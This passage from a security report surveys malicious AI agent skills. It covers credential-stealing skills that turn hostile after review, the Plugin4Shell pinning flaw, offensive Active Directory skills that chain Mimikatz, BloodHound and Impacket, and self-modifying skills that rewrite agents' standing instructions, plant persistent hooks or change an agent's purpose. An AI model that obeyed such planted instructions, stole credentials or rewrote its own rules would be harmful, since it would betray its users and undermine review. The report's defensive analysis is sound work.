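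An attacker who steals an honest developer's passwords can use that developer's account instead of waiting for a username to become free. 自由時報's *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026) reports that the TrojanPony attackers stole developers' credentials and then infected other software projects. IT之家 reports 487 affected repositories on 26 November, 20 of which belonged to legitimate developers whose accounts or projects the attackers had broken into. Someone who installed from one of those 20 would have seen a real author and that author's own history.

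Most of the others, 413, were surviving forks of the malicious skills. A fork is a copy of a repository under another user's account, and taking down the original does not remove it. GitHub users routinely make forks to adapt someone else's work, so some of these may have belonged to people who did not know the skills were malicious, and others to the attackers.

### Clean at review, hostile later

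Even a thorough review covers only one version of a skill. Researchers at Orca submitted a harmless skill to the marketplace, let it pass the security scan and added malicious instructions immediately afterwards. The marketplace scanned skills when they first appeared and again when they reached certain levels of popularity, so a change between scans could go unnoticed for some time.

The changed skill then reached existing users through an ordinary update. The marketplace's update command refreshed every installed skill at once, and users could not update a single skill, review the changes first or stay on a particular version. This complicates the usual security advice to install updates promptly. The software company Red Hat (2026) describes the same problem with Claude Code add-ons that people install straight from a repository. Anyone who reinstalls one gets whatever the repository contains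 at that moment, so a single malicious change reaches everyone who installs after it.

Zenity (2026), a company that makes security products for AI agents, reported at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August that criminals had cloned real skills and listed the copies on skills.sh under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, once the copies had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud and database passwords, and other credentials, and to send them out with details of the computer.

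A competent reviewer could have checked such a skill in its first weeks and found nothing wrong. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty packages. The empty packages contain even less for a reviewer to flag, and Zenity believes someone was reserving their names for later attacks.

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills that Zenity had identified. This stopped new installations from those listings, but users still have to delete the copies already on their computers. A marketplace that records only the number of downloads may have no way to notify them.

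### What 1.7 million downloads can show

One family of the cloned skills had more than 1.7 million installs, though the number of victims could be far smaller. Zenity stresses that the figure counts downloads, not victims, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*.

The attackers waited for downloads to accumulate before they added the hostile code, so an unknown share of the 1.7 million downloads were of a harmless version, which users who never updated still have. The total also includes every skill in the family, so a person who installed three of them counts three times. Installing a skill again on a second computer adds another download, as does each new machine that a company's automated system sets up with it. The attackers could also have inflated the number.

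Installing a hostile version does not always lead to theft. The agent may never load the skill or may refuse its instructions, or the computer may hold no valuable keys.

An invented example shows how far the install count could exceed the number of people exposed to theft. Suppose a skill shows 10,000 installs, 7,000 of them from before the attackers changed it. If half of those early installations never update, 6,500 installations have the hostile version. If the average user has installed it on two machines, that is 3,250 people. If a quarter of them ever give their agent a task that uses the skill, about 800 people are exposed to theft, and a cautious model may protect some of them. The real proportions for Zenity's family of skills are unknown.

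Download counts can also understate how many people a malicious skill affects. They may leave out people who copied the folder from a colleague or took it directly from a repository. One stolen key can open a company's shared systems, so the people harmed may include many who never installed the skill.

The 1.7 million figure did make the listings look very popular before anyone removed them, which would have reassured people deciding whether to install. The same caution applies to the 7,743 downloads of the false "clawhub" skill. Island's report gives a larger figure of more than 14 million downloads, but this covers all 7,600 repositories in the operation, only about a tenth of which posed as skills or MCP servers.

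O'Reilly's experiment is unusual because it produced both a count above 4,000 and the number of developers who ran the skill, which was 16. He created most of that gap himself, so the ratio doesn't generalize to other cases. He could count the 16 because his skill sent him a signal when it ran. For a criminal campaign, the closest equivalent would be the records on the attacker's own server.

### Changes outside the skill's folder

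An attacker can also change something a published skill refers to without changing the skill itself. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page for the user's business with Stitch, a real Google tool. According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill instructed the agent to follow setup instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those connected to skills.sh, rated the skill safe.

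AIR then asked the maintainers of a GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars to include the skill. They accepted it after a few days. Anyone who looked it up there saw the star count of the whole collection. AIR also ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the outside page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. A criminal could have used the same method to steal files or passwords.

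In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) examined the skill file in September, when it was still online in the same collection, and found no malicious line in it. The skill told the agent to rely on the current documentation, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. These instructions would be sensible for a new tool that changes often. Only the web address was wrong. Hoppe thinks that nobody who did not know Google's real address could have noticed. This is probably true of the people who saw the advertisement, but it seems too pessimistic for a professional reviewer, who could have looked up where Google hosts Stitch.

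AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. AIR counted the addresses that the script sent back, which is better evidence than a download count because the script had to run to send one. But The Hacker News points out that nobody else has confirmed the figure, and that AIR was launching its own managed marketplace at the time. The method of attack is better supported than the figure. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that skills which fetch outside content are risky because the content can change after a review. The publisher of the money-radar skill could make the same kind of change, because the skill's list of financial products was on an outside website.

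Sometimes the skill's author has no part in the change. People who write documentation often make up a web address as a placeholder, without owning it or checking who does. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found such addresses in 349 skills and 359,000 GitHub files, and that they now sent some visitors to scam pages. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only selected visitors saw the scam, and Manifold observed them on Macs. A reviewer who opened the link on another kind of computer might therefore have seen nothing wrong.

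The 349 skills are vulnerable rather than malicious. Many may never cause a problem, because an agent has little reason to visit an address that appears only as an example. The risk is greater when the skill tells the agent to open the address or when the user clicks on it.

### Plugin4Shell

Some marketplaces for coding agents pin each plugin, an add-on that can contain skills and other components, to one reviewed version. They specify that version by its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. Pinning should at least prevent hidden changes to a skill's own files.

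On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in this system that it called Plugin4Shell. It affected Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI. All four agents requested the pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

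*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin already in use without the victim doing anything. Even a company that had reviewed and pinned every plugin would have been exposed.

AIR reported the flaw in June. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as a single line of code that compares the download with the pin and stops if they differ. Anthropic fixed the problem in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot by 21 September. Google decided not to repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program, and directed users to its newer product, Antigravity.

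The "millions of agents affected" in the title of AIR's report are agents that ran the flawed software, not agents that anyone had attacked. An attacker also needed control of the plugin's repository, either as its original author or by taking it over. According to AIR's technical account, a marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, because GitHub rejects the kind of name the attack requires. If so, Copilot users were at risk mainly from plugins hosted elsewhere. Gemini CLI's flaw worked differently, so that restriction did not protect its users, who could not rely on a pin at all.

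## Skills that carry credential-theft and network-intrusion tools

Most of the malicious skills described so far concealed what they did. Some others are openly offered as tools for attacking company networks, and the people who install them presumably want them for that. ESET's *Threat Report H1 2026* (2026) counts skills that use hacking tools among the more than 3,000 it classed as malicious between March and May.

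ESET found skills for attacking Active Directory, listing the data on a target system, sending out credentials, and gaining lasting access with high privileges. The skills direct the agent to existing tools, including Mimikatz, Impacket and BloodHound. ESET does not name the skills or say how many it found.

### Active Directory and the three tools

Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's user accounts and computers. When someone logs in to a Windows computer at work, Active Directory usually checks their password and determines which files and programs they may use. It runs on servers called domain controllers. A domain administrator, who has full rights over the system, can reset other people's passwords and install software on every computer it manages.

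Ransomware groups encrypt a victim's files and demand payment for the key. A company can replace one encrypted laptop, so these groups want domain administrator rights, with which they can encrypt hundreds of machines in a night and may be able to delete the backups first.

Suppose an attacker has taken over an accounts clerk's laptop. The clerk has few rights on the network, so the attacker needs a more powerful account.

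BloodHound collects information about accounts, computers and permissions, and maps how control of one account or computer could lead to control of another. The map might show that a support technician recently logged in to the clerk's laptop and also manages a server that domain administrators use. Defenders use the same map to find and close such routes.

Mimikatz extracts passwords, password hashes and login tickets from a Windows computer's memory. An attacker with administrator rights on a laptop may be able to use it to recover the credentials of a technician who logged in earlier. A hash is often enough, because some Windows login methods accept it in place of the password.

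Impacket is a collection of Python programs that communicate with Windows computers over a network. With the technician's hash, the attacker can use it to run commands on the server, where a domain administrator's credentials may be in memory. An attacker with sufficient rights can also use it to copy the whole organisation's password hashes from a domain controller.

According to ESET, such tools often appear in ransomware and infostealer attacks. Authorised security testers use them too.

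### What a skill adds to a public tool

Anyone can download these tools for free and read their manuals. It is harder to know which one to use, in what order, and what the results mean. BloodHound's map of a large company's network may show thousands of connections, and someone has to work out which ones matter. The GitHub page for *malskill*, a collection of security skills, lists the command syntax, workflows, decision logic and edge cases that each skill gives an agent.

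An agent with such a skill could read the map, look for the technician's credentials, find the hash in a long output and try it on the server. If the login failed, the agent might find another method in the skill. Training already gives language models some of this knowledge, so how much a skill adds depends on what the model lacks.

*Demystifying Agent Tradecraft* (Hopper, 2026) describes an example from SpecterOps, the security company that makes BloodHound. After a year of connecting agents to BloodHound, a colleague found that giving them more functions did not automatically make them more capable analysts. The improved design had fewer functions, more reference material and errors the agent could recover from. This is a designer's experience rather than a measurement, but it suggests that guidance matters as well as tools.

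*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit in a controlled test. It reanalysed 180 runs in which an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 hacking challenges. The agent had the same tools throughout, but its written guidance ranged from bare tool definitions to a large bundle of attack templates and lessons from earlier attempts. The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs (77.8 per cent) with the least guidance and 39 of 45 (86.7 per cent) with the most.

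That difference of 8.9 percentage points was not statistically significant. The data fit anything from a loss of 6.8 points to a gain of 24.6, which includes the average gain of 16.2 points that an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, found for skills across many fields. Chacko and colleagues suggest that the agent needed little guidance because it could quickly see from its tools' output what had worked, but they acknowledge that the challenges may have been too easy to leave much room for improvement. None of the challenges involved Active Directory, and the agent received all the guidance at the start instead of loading it as needed, so the result is weak evidence about the skills that ESET found.

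In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested five existing hacking agents on a practice Active Directory network of five computers. With GPT-5, the agent with specialist Active Directory knowledge took over two computers, and the other four took over one each. That agent did worse than the others on 13 more general targets, so its advantage probably came from the specialist knowledge.

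On the practice network, however, 79 per cent of failures persisted even with better tools, because agents forgot credentials they had found or spent too long on a poor route. Deng and colleagues then built an agent that combined tools and expert attack patterns with better planning and memory, and it took over four of the five computers. They credit planning and memory with the gains on long attacks. A skill can supply the attack patterns and suggest an order, but it cannot by itself make an agent keep track of a long operation.

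### Evidence on low-skilled attackers

ESET argues that even low-skilled attackers can easily abuse these tools when an agent operates them. This is plausible because the agent does work that used to require training, but ESET offers no test of the claim.

The "active-directory-attacks" skill, which appears in many public collections, covers only what an attacker does after breaking into a network. Its prerequisites include the three tools, network access to a domain controller and, for most attacks, an ordinary user's login (skills.sh, *active-directory-attacks*, 2026). A novice would still need to steal or buy that login, although the infostealers that other malicious skills install collect such passwords.

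The best experiment on people using agents is in *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 40 people, paired them mainly by experience in security testing, and gave one person in each pair Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent found weaknesses on the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it.

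This shows that an agent can help a human attacker considerably, but not that it turns a novice into an expert. The experiment compared people with and without an agent and did not test skills separately. The highest score went to someone working without AI.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent alone, which is roughly what a user with nothing to contribute would get. It made 22 valid findings, far more than the average of 5.6 for people without AI, but it never got into the internal network. The people using the agent intervened 1,131 times in total, nearly half the time to tell it what to do next. A novice might not know what to tell it, though a good skill might supply some of that direction. The solo test was a single run with one model, and a stronger model might have needed less help.

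Logs left behind by attackers' AI tools also suggest that expertise still matters. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which is based on such logs, reports that novices could produce malware that technically worked, but it had limited functions and they could do little to improve it. Skilled attackers got much more from the same kind of help.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) also supports ESET's claim. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In the second half of that year, more people with low or moderate skills used Claude during live attacks, not just to prepare for them. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of an account's risk score.

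But only 54 of the accounts, or 6.5 per cent, used AI for lateral movement, and attacks on Active Directory were rare. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in high-risk activity. Their data end in March 2026, and "active-directory-attacks" first appeared on skills.sh that February, so the data are unlikely to show the effect of such skills. In the same month, Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) described attackers' use of agents as early experimentation, limited by reliability and not yet seen at scale.

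None of these studies compared novices given an Active Directory skill with novices who had only the agent, so the effect of the skill itself remains unmeasured. ESET's claim may still be right, and agents have improved since most of this evidence was collected.

### How the skills circulate

People can find these skills on public sites such as skills.sh, without going to a criminal forum. A copy of the skills.sh listing for "active-directory-attacks" saved in June 2026 showed 353 installations and 40,700 GitHub stars. The stars are for the whole collection that contains the skill, and the installation count does not show how many installers were testers, students, criminals or people who installed the whole collection.

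Copies of the skill appear in several other collections on skills.sh under the same or nearly the same name. One of these collections also has skills for writing emails and analysing spreadsheets, according to Claude Code Marketplaces' *Active Directory Attacks*. The directory says that the skill failed some security audits, "which makes sense" for something that teaches offensive techniques, and that readers need explicit permission from the target.

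The skill's text opens with a similar notice restricting it to authorised assessments, defensive work and controlled education. The notice may deter someone who doesn't know the law, but it does not check anything. Another openly offensive skill, *pentest-active-directory*, includes a practice mode and requires users to declare that they have authorisation before a live attack. It also takes a file defining the test's permitted scope. These safeguards could prevent an honest mistake, but a criminal can make the same declaration.

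### Who gets hurt

A tester who uses an openly offensive skill with the network owner's consent is meant to produce a report that helps the owner fix weaknesses, but that consent usually covers only certain computers. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, 15 of the 20 people with the agent tested something outside the permitted scope, against 2 of the 20 without it. The group with the agent made 505 such attempts, compared with 8 in the other group. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the difference remained when the researchers left them out. On a real network, those attempts might have reached another company's systems.

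An authorised test can also expose the client's passwords. Snyk warns in its audit on skills.sh that "active-directory-attacks" has the agent put passwords and hashes directly into its commands and output, where they may remain in the conversation history. Gen, another security company, audited a copy on skills.sh and notes that the agent reads data from the target network. Someone who controls part of that data could add a prompt injection aimed at the tester's agent.

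Some of the skills that ESET examined went beyond the basic administration or education their authors claimed. For example, a trainee administrator might install a skill described as a lesson in Active Directory permissions, and the agent might use it to extract colleagues' password hashes and create a hidden administrator account. This would make the employer's network less safe, and the trainee could be in serious trouble for an unintended attack. ESET names no examples, so it is unclear whether the authors were deceiving people or had described their work badly.

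When a skill hides its tools, the victim is the person who installs it. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a skill presented as a way to prepare software projects for release. It searched the project folder for passwords, private keys and cloud credentials, then uploaded them, without asking for confirmation, to a location labelled as the team's shared storage. A developer who ran it once might give away every secret in the project. The researchers confirmed 82 hidden malicious skills, 35 of which were mainly for stealing credentials and other secrets.

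ESET's Jake Moore advises people to be wary of tools that demand sweeping access for a simple task (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). That advice would help with the software-release skill if the developer noticed what it was collecting. It is less useful for a skill that tests Active Directory, because that job requires sweeping access to credentials.

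### One skill, several labels

Marketplaces and their auditors disagree widely about "active-directory-attacks", as the verdicts from early 2026 show. agentskill.sh's *active-directory-attacks* (2026) gives it almost full marks.

| Auditor | Where the verdict appears | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen | skills.sh, copy in another collection | 17 February | Medium risk |
| Gen | skills.sh | 27 February | High risk |
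| agentskill.sh | agentskill.sh | 9 March | 99 out of 100 for security |
| Snyk | skills.sh | 21 April | Critical risk |
| Socket | skills.sh | 21 April | High risk, but "not confirmed malware" |

Any change to the skill between audits probably does not explain the score of 99, because Snyk had already rated copies of it critical on skills.sh in February. The scan on agentskill.sh reported only one minor problem, a reference to an outside web address. The score may be roughly right as a sign that the skill will not attack the user's own computer, but a company would be making a serious mistake if it took the score to mean that employees can safely give the skill to their agents.

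Snyk's critical rating can be misread in the opposite way. Snyk bases it on a "malicious code pattern". According to *active-directory-attacks* from Tessl, which runs another registry, that category covers data theft, back doors and supply-chain attacks as well as credential theft. The label therefore does not distinguish a skill that secretly steals from the person who installs it from one that openly explains how to attack somebody else. Tessl shows Snyk's findings with the advice "Do not install without reviewing", which is more useful to a professional tester than a warning alone.

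Socket, another auditing company, found that the skill's abilities matched its stated purpose, and it found no hidden destination for stolen data and no deceptive installation. It still considered the skill unsuitable for general-purpose agents, and it classified as malware a separate file of advanced attacks in the same folder.

Etteib and colleagues avoid part of this confusion by giving offensive and dual-use skills their own category. They reviewed 359 skills that their attention-based detector flagged and classed 131 as malicious, 80 as offensive or dual-use, and 27 as false alarms. The reviewers could not agree on the other 121. They call a skill malicious only if it would harm the installer, the installer's environment or the agent's intended work. An Active Directory skill that works as advertised would therefore be classed as offensive or dual-use, even if a criminal wrote it for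 other criminals.

This is a sensible rule for protecting people who install skills, but it doesn't protect the owner of the network under attack. ESET's classification covers that person better, but it also labels some legitimate testing tools malicious. Etteib and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary is ambiguous and that stricter reviewers would get different results. They also argue for flagging a skill that openly announces an attack, because a harmless-looking skill could instruct the agent to install it as a second stage.

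### Sharing, restricting or removing them

Professional testers argue that sharing offensive skills helps network defenders. In September 2026, SpecterOps published a collection of 79 skills for security and software work, including analysis with BloodHound. Hopper says a knowledgeable person must review and take responsibility for contributions, and the instructions should make clear when the agent needs human approval. Automated checks look for exposed secrets and the origin of any bundled programs.

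Outflank's *Red Team AI Skills* adds that much expert knowledge is already in blog posts and conference talks, but in a form agents cannot easily use. Outflank, which makes tools for simulated attacks and contributed to the collection, wants skills to automate routine work so that testers can focus on weaknesses specific to each client. A reviewed public source also gives testers an alternative to copies from strangers, in which a hostile change could expose the passwords of every client whose network the tester examines.

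Criminals can use the same material. The collection includes help configuring Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for controlling computers during a simulated attack. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker, linked to ransomware and data theft, whose files included Cobalt Strike settings that disguised its traffic as ordinary web requests. The attacker also planned to have AI agents read articles from SpecterOps' blog, extract the techniques and reproduce them in a test lab.

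Sophos does not report that this attacker used a public skill. The case partly supports both sides, because the agents could work from the articles even if the knowledge were kept out of skills, but a ready-made skill would have saved the attacker some effort. Humans still directed and reviewed the work.

Socket comes closest to arguing for removal, writing that the file of advanced attacks "warrants immediate removal or strict review/containment" if someone finds it in a repository or among a program's components. This is good advice for a company that finds the file in its accounting software, but it is less persuasive as a rule for every marketplace, because copies already exist in many places and the tools would remain available. Keeping such skills out of general collections would at least make accidental installation less likely.

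Outflank favours sharing but does not intend to publish everything. It plans a private marketplace for skills that work with its own tools for evading security software. Keeping these skills private protects a commercial product.

AI companies can restrict the model instead of the skill. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic directs higher-risk security work through its Cyber Verification Program so that defenders can continue tasks it might otherwise block. *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) says that SpecterOps takes part in a similar OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Testers can then share a skill publicly while the AI company decides who may use its model for the most dangerous parts.

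A model's safety restrictions work as a defence only if attackers cannot easily switch to a less restricted model. Yu and colleagues chose the DeepSeek model for their experiment partly because it could support authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. An attacker could choose it for the same reason.

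## Skills that rewrite themselves or the agent's standing instructions

A skill can change after installation because its publisher or an attacker alters it, but some skills can also alter themselves. ESET found one such skill, by a Chinese-speaking author, during its scans in spring 2026. It creates a JSON file that preserves its state between sessions and a Python program that can change the skill. The skill also allows changes from outside.

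Many ordinary programs save their state, and many update themselves. A skill that does both can store something in one session and behave differently because of it in the next, and the stored content may have come from someone other than the user. ESET warns that this could make the agent unpredictable or let an attacker misuse it.

ESET calls the JSON file a persistence mechanism. The term does not necessarily imply an attacker here, because programmers also use "persistence" to mean saving data, and a JSON file cannot run by itself.

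In the online summary of its report, ESET describes self-modifying skills as "suspicious" and lists them separately from malicious ones. According to *Is this AI skill safe to install?*, the page for ESET's free skill checker, a suspicious skill behaves in a risky way, but ESET has not confirmed that it is malicious. ESET reports no theft or malware in self-modifying skills, and accepts that self-modification could in theory improve an agent's performance or adapt it to a user's changing preferences. It still advises against using any skill it rates suspicious. ESET does not say how many of the skills it scanned can modify themselves.

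### How a skill changes itself

Self-modifying skills differ in their details, but the basic loop has four steps:

1. The agent finishes a task and records the outcome, such as a correction from the user.
2. The agent derives a general rule from the record.
3. It writes the rule to a file.
4. In a later session, it loads the file and follows the rule, which produces new outcomes to record.

Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has such a loop built in, which Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Practice Makes Unsafe*. By default, after ten rounds of tool use, Hermes starts a second model run in the background to review its skills. This run can take up to 16 steps and can edit only skills and memory. Under its instructions, it should improve the skill in use before creating a new one, and should not save one-off events or failures specific to one computer. It cannot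 change skills that the user has pinned or that came with Hermes.

These limits are sensible, but the review starts whether or not the task succeeded, and the model may draw the wrong lesson from it. Even a real success is weak evidence for a general rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that a successful update has only been shown to be useful in one place, which is "not permission for broader reuse".

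Suppose the travel-expenses skill kept a log and could edit its own SKILL.md. The firm pays at most €40 for a dinner in Portugal.

In the first session, an employee back from Lisbon asks the agent to prepare an expense claim. The agent fails to open the allowances file, assumes a dinner limit of €60 and fills in the form. The employee is in a hurry and says thanks. The agent logs, "Dinner limit in Portugal is €60. Claim accepted." Both statements are false, because the limit is €40 and the accounts department hasn't seen the claim yet.

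In the second session, the employee has been to Porto. The agent finds the log entry and uses the same limit, and the employee again raises no objection. With two apparent successes recorded, the agent extends its guess about Portugal to every foreign country by adding a line to SKILL.md: "For trips abroad, allow €60 for dinner. There is no need to check the allowances file."

In the third session, the employee claims for a trip to Warsaw, where the firm pays €30. The agent loads SKILL.md and follows the new line like any other. It no longer opens the file that would have exposed the mistake. When the accounts department rejects the claim, the employee may look at SKILL.md and find a clear rule, with no sign that the agent, not the firm, wrote it.

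Nobody attacked the skill in this example, but an attacker could cause the same result by getting just one false entry into the log, perhaps through text on a receipt.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar failure in a simulation. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests and kept a memory of its actions and the ratings it received. The researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings.

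This was one simulated setting with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the agent stored the rule in its memory rather than in a skill. A skill could make the problem worse. In related tests, Shao and colleagues told agents to treat stored memories as references, not rules, which reduced the average rate of unsafe responses from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. That instruction is harder to apply to a SKILL.md file, because the agent is supposed to follow it.

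### Which files a skill may change

A self-modifying skill may change its own files, those of other skills, or the agent's standing instruction files. Which files it changes determines how far a mistake spreads and whether deleting the skill removes the mistake.

| Where the change is | When it normally takes effect | After the user deletes the skill |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own files | When a task calls for the skill | The change disappears |
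| Another skill's files | When a task calls for the other skill | The change remains |
| Standing instruction files | In every session | The change remains |

A skill that rewrites its own description is an exception to the first row. Descriptions load at the start of every session, so the new text can influence the agent before any task calls for the skill, and may lead the agent to use the skill more often.

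*Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a safety analysis of OpenClaw, sorts the agent's persistent files by function. Skills determine what the agent can do, files such as SOUL.md and AGENTS.md determine how it behaves, and MEMORY.md holds what it has learned. Only skills can contain code, while the other files influence the agent through natural language. A change to a skill's script can therefore do more immediate damage than a new line in SOUL.md, even though it affects fewer tasks.

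When one skill changes another, it undermines any earlier review of the changed skill. If the user had already checked an invoicing skill, a self-modifying skill could copy the €60 rule into it, and the user would have no particular reason to check it again. The copied content can also be malicious. In laboratory tests on six models, *EVOMAL* (2026) found that agents could imitate a planted malicious skill when writing their own skills, and that the harm persisted after the planted skill was gone.

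Several self-improving skills are designed to move their lessons into the standing instruction files, a step many of them call promotion. A security check on ClawHub's *Jose Self Improving Agent* warns that this turns ordinary corrections into "durable system-like instructions". If the travel-expenses skill promoted its dinner rule to AGENTS.md, the agent might also apply the rule when booking a restaurant for a client.

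Users may not notice this. ClawHub's *Eternal Adaptive Brain* describes a skill that adds text to such files automatically, without a preview or a request for approval, and can also generate changes to SKILL.md. ClawHub's *Self-Improvement System* describes a milder case. The check calls the skill "not malicious", but the skill creates memory files that can steer later sessions without clear confirmation from the user.

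### Instructions that outlive the skill

One of the skills in VirusTotal's February posts, devinism, calls itself the first AI religion and a "benign memetic virus" meant to show how ideas spread between agents. Its installation instructions are to download and run a script that copies the skill into the agent's skills folder and adds "reminders" to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md. The agent then reads these reminders even during unrelated tasks.

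Deleting the skill's folder may leave those lines in place. VirusTotal calls the result a "cognitive rootkit", after a type of malware that hides deep in a computer's system. The lines are easier to find than a rootkit because anyone can open SOUL.md and read them, but few people would think to look there after removing a skill. Devinism's message may be harmless, but VirusTotal is more concerned that another skill could use the same method to tell the agent to run commands without asking.

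An honest skill can also leave text behind after it is uninstalled. OpenClaw's *self-improving agent* reports a security audit of a skill that saves lessons and adds some of them to the agent's future guidance. The audit found this behaviour disclosed and consistent with the skill's purpose, but warned that uninstalling the skill removes neither its saved history nor the guidance it has already added. Someone who uninstalls it because the agent has started behaving oddly will have to find and delete the lessons, though someone who is switching to a different skill may be glad to keep them.

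Another skill described in VirusTotal's posts, wake-up, offers agents membership in a "collective consciousness". Its SKILL.md directs the agent to recruit other agents. The service behind the skill counts recruits as "infections" and records who referred each one. The skill also installs HEARTBEAT.md and tells the agent to process it every four hours. Each time, the agent contacts the skill's server to upload text, collect new instructions and check for updates.

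The server's operator can therefore give the agent new instructions long after the user installs the skill. VirusTotal thinks the current version may be an art project or a social experiment, and it does not report whether any agent recruited another. In a company, however, people might trust a recommendation from a colleague's agent more than one from a stranger. VirusTotal warns that an agent with such instructions could promote unchecked software to employees and other agents.

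*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found openly hostile versions of both ideas among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. The project-init skill includes a setup script that adds a hook to Claude Code's settings. A hook is a command that an agent program runs automatically at a certain moment, in this case the start of a session. Every later session downloads and runs code that the attacker controls, even if the user never uses project-init again. Because the hook is in the agent's settings, deleting the skill's folder would not remove it.

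Two other skills in the collection, moltbookagent and publish-dist, change the agent's stated purpose. A helper script finds the sentence in the agent's prompt that describes its purpose and replaces it with one about serving the skill author's project. It then adds instructions to collect other agents' prompts and spread the project to them. The agent might still do useful work for its owner while also working for the skill author's project.

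Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7 per cent) mainly targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions. Most of the others delivered conventional malware. The true proportion could be higher, because the collection began with skills that someone had already reported, and an extra line in AGENTS.md is probably harder to notice than an infostealer.

### Self-improving skills on ClawHub

People have good reasons to want a skill that learns. An employee, for example, would rather correct a recurring mistake in expense claims once than in every claim.

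There is also some evidence that learning helps. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a model refine skills over 100 rounds, using feedback from harmless tasks only. Agents then completed 9.6 percentage points more of their harmless tasks than they did with the original skills. In tests by Mao and colleagues, agents got better at harmless tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method.

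ClawHub offers many self-improving skills and publishes security checks on them. One of these, *Self-Evolve*, has instructions that permit the agent to change its configuration, its prompts, other skills, the standing instruction files and any other file in its workspace without asking the user. They also permit the agent to install tools and publish new skills on ClawHub. The listing showed 9,300 downloads.

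Both VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner rated Self-Evolve suspicious. OpenClaw's scanner described it as "coherent with its stated mission but too broad", and potentially dangerous for most users. The skill tells the agent not to delete personal data or leak secrets, but the scanner flagged these limits as vague and unenforceable. The limits exist only in the skill's text, which the agent has permission to rewrite.

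ClawHub's *Self_Improving_ClawAgent* (2026) gives a "Review" verdict, dated 5 April, to a skill that uses generated Python code to overwrite its own SKILL.md. The code first makes a backup and checks that the file is in the permitted folder. But the skill also requests access to read the whole workspace, which could include saved passwords and keys. The scanner found no code that sent data out, but warned that the skill could add some later by modifying itself.

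Security checks on the same skill can appear to contradict each other. ClawHub's *Agent Self-Evolve* describes a skill that records lessons during each interaction, combines them daily and reviews them in more depth every week. The daily run can change code and skills while the user is away. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, flagged a risk that mistaken conclusions or hostile text in the logs could spread automatically into code, skills and long-term memory, but all 65 antivirus vendors that checked the skill through VirusTotal rated it clean.

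Both results can be correct, since the skill may contain no malware. VirusTotal's own audit can also give mixed results. ClawHub's *Self Improving Agent* (2026) shows that a skill passed this audit on 11 May, although its summary warned that the skill loads and runs any Python code in a certain folder. VirusTotal considered this consistent with the purpose of a learning agent, but a significant risk if someone tampered with the folder.

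OpenClaw's scanner rated two other self-improving skills benign. ClawHub's *Openclaw Self Improve* (2026), rated in April, works on a code repository the user chooses and requires approval for its changes. ClawHub's *Self-Improving Agent (Anti-Loop Hardened)* (2026), rated in March, logs errors and lessons and has safeguards against feedback loops.

These verdicts seem to depend more on how much a skill may change and whether a person approves each change than on whether the skill learns. This is a reasonable way to judge skills, but small differences between the verdicts should not carry much weight. GPT-5 mini, a language model, produced at least three of them.

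### What a review can approve

A self-modifying skill replaces some of its own files during use, so the skill that runs a month after review may differ from the one the reviewer approved, even though it has the same name.

Mao and colleagues express the change in a short formula:

*L*ₜ₊₁ = *E*(*L*ₜ, *Q*ₜ, *T*ₜ)

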